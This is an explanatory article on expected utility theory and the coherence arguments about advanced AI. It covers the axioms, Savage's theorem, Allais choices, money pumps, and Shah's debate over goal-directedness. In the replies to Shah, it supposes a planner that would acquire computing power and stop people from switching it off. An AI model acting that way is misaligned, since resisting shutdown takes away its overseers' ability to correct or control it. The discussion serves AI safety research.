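# What expected utility maximisation does and does not determine about advanced agents

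## What is expected utility maximisation, and what must be supplied to it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent following the theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it weights these numbers by the probability of each outcome, and it picks the action with the highest weighted average. "Agent" here means anything that chooses among options, usually a person but also a firm or a machine.

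Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money is worth less to its owner the more of it he has, so paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick later took utility to be pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists now say only that an outcome has more utility for an agent if the agent prefers it. The preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners also has a utility function.

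### The formula

For an action a, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × U(o(a, s))

Here s is a state of the world, something outside the agent's control that affects how things turn out. The states cover every possibility without overlapping, so exactly one is actual. Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, the probability the agent gives it, and the credences add up to 1. The outcome of doing a when s is the actual state is o(a, s), described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. U gives the utility of that outcome, and Σₛ means "add up over all the states".

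Take a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk, with a credence of 0.6 in rain.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it scores 5, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The choice changes because being dry but encumbered is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway. The formula therefore needs the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking, and it is not obvious where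 anyone would get those sizes.

### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied an answer in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and asked what those preferences must be like for suitable utilities to exist. Write L ≽ M if the agent prefers L to M or is indifferent between them, and L ~ M if it is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms are these:

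- Completeness: for all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find that it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is a probability p such that M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

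Continuity looks the strangest of the four axioms because it implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that might lead to it. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a very small risk of being run over. Continuity does exclude views on which one outcome has infinite value, as eternal life has in Pascal's argument for believing in God. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes several attempts to do without the axiom.

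Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ is Σᵢ pᵢ × u(xᵢ). Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem.

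A simple example shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.6, then u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

That one measurement also determines some of the agent's other preferences. Suppose the agent must choose between an even chance of A or B and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent must prefer the even chance. The same preference follows from the axioms without using utilities. By independence, the agent may replace B with the 60% lottery that it finds equally good. The even chance then becomes an 80% chance of A (50% plus half of 60%) with C otherwise,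 which the agent prefers to a 70% chance. This step assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chances, not the number of draws. The proof of the theorem generalises this argument. Continuity provides an equally good lottery over the best and worst outcomes for every outcome between them, independence allows the substitutions, and each lottery reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst.

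The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, A, B and C score 30, 26 and 20, the two gambles score 28 and 27, and the preference between them is unchanged. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The size of the unit and the position of zero are therefore free choices, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. This makes it meaningless to call an outcome "worth 0.6" on its own, or "twice as good" as another. Ratios of gaps between utilities are meaningful. For example, the step from C to B is 60% of the step from C to A on every such scale.

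Utilities also cannot, on their own, be compared between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who share every preference over holidays, including lotteries over them, though one thinks the best destination is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption about how the two scales line up.

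### Savage: credences from preferences

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, but in most decisions the agent has to supply them. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to judge for herself how likely bad weather is. Even if she has good statistics for the region, she still has to judge how far they apply to today.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them. The agent has preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Suppose it prefers $100 to nothing, and can choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if the morning train is late. If it picks the bet on rain, then by Savage's definition it considers rain more likely. One of his axioms ensures that the size of the prize does not affect which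 event counts as more likely. Another, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of the independence axiom by requiring the agent to ignore any state in which two acts lead to the same outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, they determine a single probability function, which serves as the agent's credences, and a utility function, again unique up to scale and zero point. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility on those two functions.

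Savage's theorem requires an agent to have preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, including "constant acts" that bring about the same outcome whatever happens. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that this is implausible. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, there has to be an act that produces it even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. A rival theorem by Ethan Bolker, which Richard Jeffrey made the basis of his own decision theory, avoids such acts but gives a weaker result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two different pairs of credences and utilities can fit the same preferences, and the pairs may differ even on which of two events is more probable. How much we can infer from an agent's preferences therefore depends on how rich a set of preferences we assume it has.

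### Computing, acting as if, and ought

People who say that an agent "maximises expected utility" may mean any of three things.

People who say that an agent maximises expected utility may mean that it has internal credences and utilities and uses them to calculate and compare expected utilities. They may mean only that its choices match those of something that did this calculation, which makes it an as-if maximiser. Or they may mean that it ought to choose this way and is irrational if it doesn't. Neither representation theorem establishes more than the as-if claim. A lookup table that lists one choice for every pair of lotteries could satisfy all four axioms without doing any arithmetic. Conversely, a trader who works out expected utilities on paper but keeps making mistakes does compute them, yet the trader's choices may fit no utility function.

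Some philosophers have tried to infer from the as-if claim what the agent actually believes and desires. Lyle Zynda, and later Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, objected that whenever an agent can be described as maximising expected utility with credences that obey the laws of probability, other descriptions fit the same preferences. In some of these, the agent's credences break those laws and the agent does not maximise expected utility. Something besides the preferences must therefore determine which description is true. Many economists treat utility as a convenient summary of preferences, while others hold that it measures something real, such as strength of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both views to the middle of the twentieth century.

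The model is also very demanding if taken literally as a claim about computation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, because the agent updates its beliefs exactly and searches a space of possible futures that grows exponentially. The "ought" claim is separate from both of the others. Decades of experiments have shown that people depart from the theory in many real choices, which counts against it as a description of them but leaves open whether they should conform to it. Whether the axioms bind every rational agent is a separate question that is still debated.

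### What the theory does not provide

The formula gives a result only after someone supplies the outcomes, the options, the utilities, the credences, and the link from actions to outcomes. The representation theorems replace the numbers with a complete ranking of lotteries or acts, but someone still has to supply that ranking.

The description of an outcome must include everything that matters. For a person planning a day out with friends, "I have a bathing suit" leaves out too much, because the suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so the outcome has to mention the place. But if a theorist may split outcomes as finely as she likes, she can explain away any apparent breach of the axioms by redescribing the outcomes, and the theory rules nothing out. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, therefore counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality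 requires indifference between them.

The options are the rows of the table. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to live on a boat or stay in one's home town, without knowing whether the boat is seaworthy. Renting a boat for a month to find out might be better than either, but if nobody has thought of that option, it has no row and the formula cannot rank it.

Utilities and credences are separate inputs, and a problem with either one can lead an agent astray. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. If its goal is to deliver a pizza but its map mislabels a highway as the destination, it will leave the pizza in traffic, and it may still be maximising expected utility perfectly. The axioms require consistency but otherwise put no limit on what an agent values, and obeying the laws of probability does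 not make its credences accurate. A theorist can replace the agent's credences with objective chances, or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, without changing the algebra.

The umbrella example makes it easy to overlook the link from action to outcome. Carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather, so the formula uses the same credence in rain whichever action the walker takes. When an action affects the state of the world, or is evidence about it, the agent needs the probability of each outcome on the supposition that it takes that action. Decision theorists disagree about how to define that probability.

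### From economics to advanced AI

Economists have mostly used the model to describe and predict human behaviour, but writers on AI used it to forecast how machines that did not yet exist would behave. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He also argued that self-improving systems would come to clarify their goals, represent them as economic utility functions and try to "approximate rational economic behavior". In one of his examples, which became a stock illustration, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland spends a lot of money on taxis and ends up where they started.

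Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, developed the same line of thought in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety. The essay opens with the question of why an artificial intelligence would have any use for a formalism that happens to be popular in textbooks. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the core of the answer, which is that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if its behaviour can't be viewed as fitting one consistent ordering of preferences. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect and worse in none.

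Part of Omohundro's forecast is that such systems will contain a representation of their goals as a utility function. Arbital's claim is that an observer can view their behaviour as if it maximised expected utility. Later writers have often conflated the two claims. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a discussion paper from the economics institute IZA, treats expected utility maximisation as a perspective that economics and AI share. The argument for applying it to advanced agents is still disputed, and *There are no coherence theorems* is one reply to that argument.

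## Does expected utility maximisation rule out any behaviour?

Expected utility maximisation rules out some behaviour only if we limit what counts as an outcome. If we fix a list of outcomes in advance, many patterns of choice violate the axioms, including at least one that is common among people. But any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can describe outcomes however we like, for example by including the date, the agent's feelings or the options it turned down.

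### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case of people breaking the axioms. He imagined two separate choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

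Many people take the certain $1 million in one choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other. Both answers seem sensible. Few people want to risk a fortune they could have for certain, but when they will probably win nothing either way, it seems worth accepting a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large.

No utility function fits both answers. Preferring the certain million means that

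u($1M) > 0.89 u($1M) + 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million means that

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1M),

which is the opposite. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($5M) = 1, taking the certain million requires u($1M) to be above 10/11, about 0.909, and taking the 10% chance requires it to be below 10/11.

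Ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the pattern. Someone who gets little extra utility from another $4M has a high u($1M), so they should take both the certain million and the 11% chance of a million.

The axiom that fails is independence. Savage gave the usual answers himself when he first met the choices, and changed one of them after laying the options out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

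| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The certain million and the gamble pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do the 11% chance and the 10% chance. Independence requires the agent to ignore those tickets when making either choice, and the two choices are identical on the remaining eleven tickets.

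### One number per outcome

The axioms allow a very short description of an agent's choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Without any axioms, we would need a list of 45 answers to describe which outcome the agent would choose from each pair. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so no list could cover every pair. But if the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers, one utility for each outcome, determine every choice between lotteries.

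This makes the theory testable. Two of the ten numbers are arbitrary, since they only set the zero and the unit. After we measure the other eight, any further choice between lotteries could contradict them. The Allais case has three outcomes, which leaves only one number to measure, so two choices are enough for a contradiction.

The utilities can be any numbers, so even someone who prefers $0 to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million can satisfy all four axioms. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that if an agent knows exactly which outcome each action leads to, the axioms require only that its preferences over outcomes be transitive.

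### Adding regret to the outcome

The Allais contradiction depends on "$0" being the same outcome in both choices, but it arguably isn't. Someone who takes the gamble and draws ticket 1 has turned down a certain million and may regret it for life, whereas someone who wins nothing on the 10% chance would probably have won nothing whichever option they chose.

Let r be the utility of "nothing, after turning down a certain million", and let the other outcomes have utilities u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 0.9 and u($5M) = 1. If r = −1, the certain million has an expected utility of 0.9 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.891. The 10% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.10, and the 11% chance of $1 million has 0.099. The usual answers, the certain million and the 10% chance of $5 million, therefore both maximise expected utility.

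If the person dreads that regret, the new description is more accurate. But a theorist can also add regret without knowing whether the person feels any, and pick whatever value of r makes the answers fit.

If the theorist keeps the new description fixed, further choices can still contradict it. With r = −1, a gamble with a 99% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the person should prefer it to the certain million. If she refuses that gamble too, she violates the axioms under the new list of outcomes as well. The theorist could reply that losing at such good odds brings more regret, and split the outcome again. Any fixed list of outcomes rules out some behaviour, but a theorist who can add to the list after every surprise never has to admit a violation.

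### Paying to go round in a circle

Transitivity has the same weakness. Suppose a trader starts with an apple. On Monday it pays a cent to swap the apple for a banana, on Tuesday another cent to swap the banana for cherries, and on Wednesday a third cent to swap the cherries for an apple. It has its apple back and is three cents poorer. If the outcomes are "has an apple", "has a banana" and "has cherries", the trader's preferences are circular and the trades are a money pump, a series of trades that it finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with a sure loss.

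The description of each outcome can also include the date. Suppose a banana on Monday, cherries on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday are each worth five cents to the trader, and any other fruit on those days is worth nothing to it. Keeping the apple throughout would be worth five cents. Making the three trades gives the trader fifteen cents' worth of fruit for the three cents it paid, a gain of twelve. On this description, keeping the apple would have been a mistake.

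We can't tell from the trades alone whether the trader is confused or likes variety. Watching for another week won't help, because a banana next Monday is a different outcome from a banana this Monday. If we required the trader to value each fruit the same every day, trading in a circle would again be a mistake, but the four axioms don't include that requirement.

### How finely may outcomes be distinguished?

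Philosophers were arguing about this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. Philip Pettit held that people want things because of the properties they see in them, so whether two options are "the same" depends on which properties the chooser cares about. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), described a man whose holiday preferences seem circular. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

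The man breaks transitivity if "staying at home" is one outcome, but his preferences no longer form a circle if "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" are different outcomes. Transitivity then implies that he prefers staying at home having turned down Rome to staying at home having turned down the mountains. He can never act on that preference, because nobody can offer him the choice. If his only options are two ways of staying at home, he isn't turning down a trip to either place.

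Broome's remedy is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice is such a reason, so staying at home can count as two different outcomes, depending on what the man turned down. For the trader, the same fruit on different days is a single outcome unless there is some reason to want a banana on a Monday in particular. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a similar rule. Such a rule lets the axioms exclude some behaviour again, but what they exclude depends on what it is reasonable to care about, and people disagree about that. For example, whether the usual Allais answers break independence depends on whether regret is a good reason for a preference.

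James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), went further than Broome on what choices can reveal. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third. Dreier argued that even these choices wouldn't reveal circular preferences. The Y she turned down and the Y she later chose were available at different times and alongside different alternatives, so we need not treat them as the same option. He proposed asking her whether she was making any such distinction. If she says she wasn't, her preferences are inconsistent by her own account.

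Dreier's approach lets the agent decide what matters, whereas Broome's holds the agent to a standard of reasonableness. Under Dreier's approach, choices alone don't show which differences the agent cares about, so we have to believe what it tells us or find out some other way. Dreier also thought that "maximise expected utility" was misleading advice, because someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximise, and someone who obeys them is already maximising expected utility. He preferred to advise people to attend to the axioms.

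Both remedies are harder to apply to an unfamiliar machine than to a person, because we have no settled view of what such a machine could reasonably care about, and its reports about itself may be inaccurate or absent.

### Shah's construction

Shah applied the point to forecasts about AI. He considered the argument that if people could spot an inconsistency in a much smarter agent's behaviour, the agent could spot it too. On this argument, we should expect the agent's behaviour to look consistent and so model it as an expected utility maximiser. Many people also believe that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepted that such an agent would look like an expected utility maximiser to us, but argued that every agent does.

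He began with an agent's policy, a rule for what it does in every situation it could meet. Let h be a history, the whole sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Shah's utility function gives an agent 1 at each step where it follows its policy and 0 at each step where it departs from it, so the agent's actual policy, whatever it is, scores better than the alternatives. An even simpler function gives every history the same utility, but then all actions tie for best.

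The version that adds up points step by step needs a small change, because a robot can sometimes score more by deviating from its policy. Suppose the policy is to twitch twice and then switch itself off, which earns 3 points. If the robot refused to switch off at the third step, it would miss that point, but it could then follow its policy for ten more steps and finish with 12. We can avoid this by scoring whole histories, giving 1 to each history in which every action agrees with the policy and 0 to every other history.

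Shah gave three examples of agents that maximise a utility function of this sort: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent with a random policy, which assigns an arbitrary action to each history. Nobody can run a money pump on any of them, because it is hard to say what would count as a loss to a twitching robot. Yet none of them is goal-directed, a term Shah left to intuition. Roughly, an agent is goal-directed if the future outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about best explain that behaviour, and no future outcome explains the twitching.

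Shah argued that even an intelligent agent, the kind the forecasts concern, could behave this way, because a twitching robot could contain a superb model of the world that had no effect on its movements. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such a robot, but pointed out that this is an argument about the people who build AI systems. It can't come from the theorem, which applies to the twitching robot as much as to anything else.

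He argued that familiar worries about expected utility maximisers depend on goals in the same way. Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them, so it assumes goal-directedness. The worry that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe makes sense for errors about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. But a function over histories is also slightly wrong if we change its value from 0 to 1 for a single history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, and the resulting harm is minor. Functions that refer to broad features of the world are a small and special group.

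Shah conceded that if engineers build an agent with an explicit utility function, he would expect goal-directed behaviour most of the time. An explicit function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to produce such behaviour.

### One run and the whole policy

AI Impacts (2021), a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. This makes it easy to explain a single run of behaviour after the fact. One reply is that such explanations work only because we have seen too little of the agent's behaviour. If we also knew what it would have done in situations that never arose, the claim that it maximises expected utility might have some content. Decision theorists often think of preferences in terms of such hypothetical choices. Bales (2023), in *Will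 AI Avoid Exploitation?*, for instance, treats an AI system's preference for one gamble over another as a disposition to choose it if offered both.

Shah's function already uses the whole policy, so knowing the whole policy is not enough on its own. Consider a machine with a dial and two buttons. The left button always delivers a banana. The right button delivers an apple with the probability shown on the dial, and otherwise nothing. Suppose we know that the agent would press right at 30%, left at 60% and right at 90%, and that it strictly prefers its choice each time.

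If the only outcomes are an apple, a banana and nothing, these dispositions break the axioms. The expected utility of pressing right is

p × u(apple) + (1 − p) × u(nothing),

which either rises steadily with p, falls steadily or stays the same. It can't be above the utility of a banana at 30%, below it at 60% and above it again at 90%. A record of one press could never have shown this, so the extra knowledge does help.

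But if an outcome may include the reading on the dial and the button the agent pressed, we can give utility 1 to "pressed right at 30%", "pressed left at 60%" and "pressed right at 90%", and 0 to everything else. All three dispositions are then consistent with expected utility maximisation. So even when we know the agent's full policy, the theory can rule out behaviour only if the utility function has to ignore how the agent got its fruit. Bales also treats the model's usefulness as a separate matter. He adds a premise to the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility, namely that knowing this would help us predict what the AI will do.

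### End states and whole histories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries at a single moment. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, and once one has happened, the agent's preferences among the rest no longer matter. Most of the choices are hypothetical, since nobody could offer the agent every pair of lotteries. Forecasts about AI, however, concern a system's observed behaviour over days or years. Before we can apply the theorem to that behaviour, we have to decide what its "outcomes" are.

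We could treat the end state, a snapshot of the world when the behaviour is over, as the outcome. Expected utility maximisation then rules out a lot of behaviour. The fruit trader finishes with its original apple and three cents less, so if it prefers more money to less in the final state, its trades were a mistake.

But many ordinary preferences aren't about end states. A marathon runner wants to reach the finish line by running, even though a taxi would also get them there. Somebody who wants to win at chess without cheating, or to keep a promise because it is a promise, cares about how things happen as well as how they end up. Shah also made this objection, and added that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have a utility function over snapshots of the world.

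Restricting utility functions to end states also rules out less behaviour than it seems to. A complete physical description of the world on Wednesday evening includes traces of earlier events, such as footprints, receipts and memories. A utility function over such descriptions could give high utility only to worlds whose traces show that a robot twitched in a certain pattern. To rule that out, we have to use a coarse description that mentions only a few features, such as who owns which fruit. Deciding which features to mention is the same problem that Broome and Dreier faced.

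Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, face a version of this problem. They usually assume that states are "Markov", meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents built on deep neural networks construct their own states, which may never be Markov. A researcher who describes such an agent as maximising a reward "over states" therefore still has to ask which differences between situations the agent's states capture.

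The other option is to define utility over whole histories. The runner, the honest chess player, the keeper of promises and the man who would regret turning down a million can then all count as maximising expected utility, but so can the twitching robot and a trader who pays to trade in circles for ever.

One intermediate choice is to assume that an agent's total utility is the sum of how good each day was, and that the same circumstances are equally good on any day. This allows someone to value a honeymoon after it is over while still counting the trader's circle as a waste of three cents. But it would exclude some reasonable people, such as anyone who enjoys a meal less because they ate it the day before. The axioms don't favour this restriction or any other, so anyone who uses one has to defend it separately.

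### Replies to Shah

Most of Shah's critics accept his construction and dispute what follows from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But we can't use that function to predict the object's behaviour, because we would have to know the behaviour to write the function down. The essay proposes testing instead whether modelling something as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it.

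Chess programs pass the test because, although we can work out a program's next move from its source code by hand, it is far quicker to ask what someone who wanted to win would do. The twitching robot fails because a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts as much as a long one that simulates the world and then looks for the action whose consequences match what the robot actually does.

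The essay also distinguishes the robot from a planner with the same utility function. Suppose someone described the consequences of the twitching in extreme detail, without mentioning the robot, and built a machine to search for ways to make that description true. The machine would have reason to acquire computing power and to stop anyone from switching it off. The twitching robot has the same utility function in Shah's sense but does neither. So if we know only that a system's behaviour maximises a certain function, we don't know whether it would look for another way to score well if something blocked its usual one.

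Shah replied that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they don't need to worry about their laptops taking over the world. He thought the essay was compatible with his own position, because it bases the case for concern on goal-directedness rather than utility maximisation. This example is a problem for any test that depends on what a particular observer finds convenient. It is less of a problem for a test based on the length of the shortest accurate program, although that length depends somewhat on the programming language.

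AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) makes a different objection, that behaviour can be incoherent even if an outsider can rationalise it, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. If the fruit trader doesn't care about dates, it has made a mistake, even if an observer could come up with preferences that would justify its trades. This is close to Dreier's remedy, and both require some way to learn what the agent cares about other than by observing its choices.

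One reviewer of Shah's post agreed that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour but doubted that Yudkowsky had claimed they did. The reviewer read the argument as starting with an agent that has goals and concluding that expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. This reading would make the argument valid, and it fits Omohundro's definition of an AI as something with goals, but it also means that the goals can't be derived from the theorem. The reviewer conceded that the conclusion is vacuous without further constraints on the utility function, and thought researchers should look for better assumptions.

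In 2026 commenters on the post argued about whether training constrains behaviour in a way the theorem doesn't. One side pointed out that developers train AI systems in environments that grade results. A system that loses resources through circular trades gets a lower grade than one that doesn't, so training will eliminate any preference for such trades, even if that preference is easy to imagine in theory. Evolution has done something similar, which is why animals mostly behave from day to day as if they had ranked desires.

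The other side thought this was a good argument, but for a separate premise. To infer the behaviour people worry about from an agent's competence, we need to know that the agent cares about outcomes and that competent agents which care about outcomes will behave that way. Training on results may well make the first of these true, but that depends on how developers choose to train their systems and on what the training produces, neither of which follows from the axioms.

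One example in the exchange is a class of teenagers trading pretend shares. None of them cares about finishing with the most money, but they all want the share prices to spell out their favourite numbers. They will keep passing up easy profits, and given what they want, this isn't a mistake. The reply was that these pupils will soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who trades consistently. That is a reason to expect consistent prices if at least a few pupils want to get rich, but it doesn't give the others a reason to want money.

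## Would a capable agent have to maximise expected utility?

The axioms can't give an agent goals. But suppose an agent already has some, and we have settled on a list of outcomes that captures what it cares about. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that a capable agent of this kind will behave like an expected utility maximiser, because any other agent sometimes throws away things it wants. Writers on AI call this the coherence argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

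1. If we can't describe an agent as maximising expected utility, there are situations in which it will follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to describe a sufficiently advanced agent as maximising expected utility.

An agent can lose out in this way without anyone trying to cheat it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator with a fixed budget. He moves some money so that two more children survive and eight fewer old people do. Elsewhere he makes a change that saves two more old people and one fewer child. If he makes the second change twice, the same number of children survive as before he changed anything, but four more old people die. However many old people's lives he thinks a child's life is worth, he would have done better to leave the budget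 alone.

### Paying a penny to stay put

Yudkowsky's essay describes a circle of trades like the fruit trader's, but with pizza. A man prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps for onion and back to mushroom.

This only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose he knows all three offers in advance, and he would pay the penny at the last swap, from onion back to mushroom. He can see that he would accept that swap, so taking the onion slice would leave him with mushroom and a penny less. He prefers pineapple to that, so he stops at pineapple and loses nothing.

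The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a version in *Money-Pump Arguments* that catches people who do look ahead. An exploiter makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay a penny and keep the mushroom slice.
2. Swap mushroom for onion.
3. Swap mushroom for pineapple.

The man would accept the third offer, since he prefers pineapple to mushroom. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion now and pineapple later, and he would take the onion. The first offer is then a choice between mushroom less a penny and onion. If he prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, he pays, though he could have kept the same slice for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in price don't affect his preferences, the exploiter can extend the series until he pays over a million dollars.

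The man could escape by deciding at the start to refuse everything and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson examines six accounts of what sticking to a plan might involve and rejects them all as defences of circular preferences. He considers it irrational to act against what one prefers at the time, and if sticking to the plan means changing one's preferences, the original ones were evidently a problem. His argument is less persuasive for machines, because a programmer can write an agent that picks a plan and then carries it out. But an agent with circular preferences would have trouble picking the plan, because whichever pizza a plan ends with, the agent prefers another.

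### Ties and lotteries

Transitivity also excludes some preferences that don't run in a circle. One of Gustafsson's examples is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the lumps in each pair. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three.

We can turn her preferences into a circle by adding small charges. Let one lump be free, two lumps cost 1 cent and three lumps cost 2 cents. She still prefers three lumps to one, but she now prefers one lump to two and two to three, because the extra cent breaks each tie. The three-offer pump then works on her. If a cent didn't break the tie, she would be unable to compare the cups rather than indifferent between them, and that would violate completeness.

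Someone who violates independence might prefer $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, the same pattern as the Allais choices. Suppose she owns a ticket that gives her the coin toss if a die lands on 1 to 4, and nothing otherwise, so she has a one-in-three chance of $3 million. An exploiter tells her that if the die lands on 1 to 4, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss.

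She knows she would accept the offer, and that accepting would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the ticket she has. He will agree not to make the offer if she gives him a dollar, so she does. She could have kept the ticket for nothing and turned down the million when he offered it, which would have left her a dollar better off however the die and the coin landed. She pays to protect herself from her own later choice, and she wouldn't need to if she could rely on herself to refuse the million.

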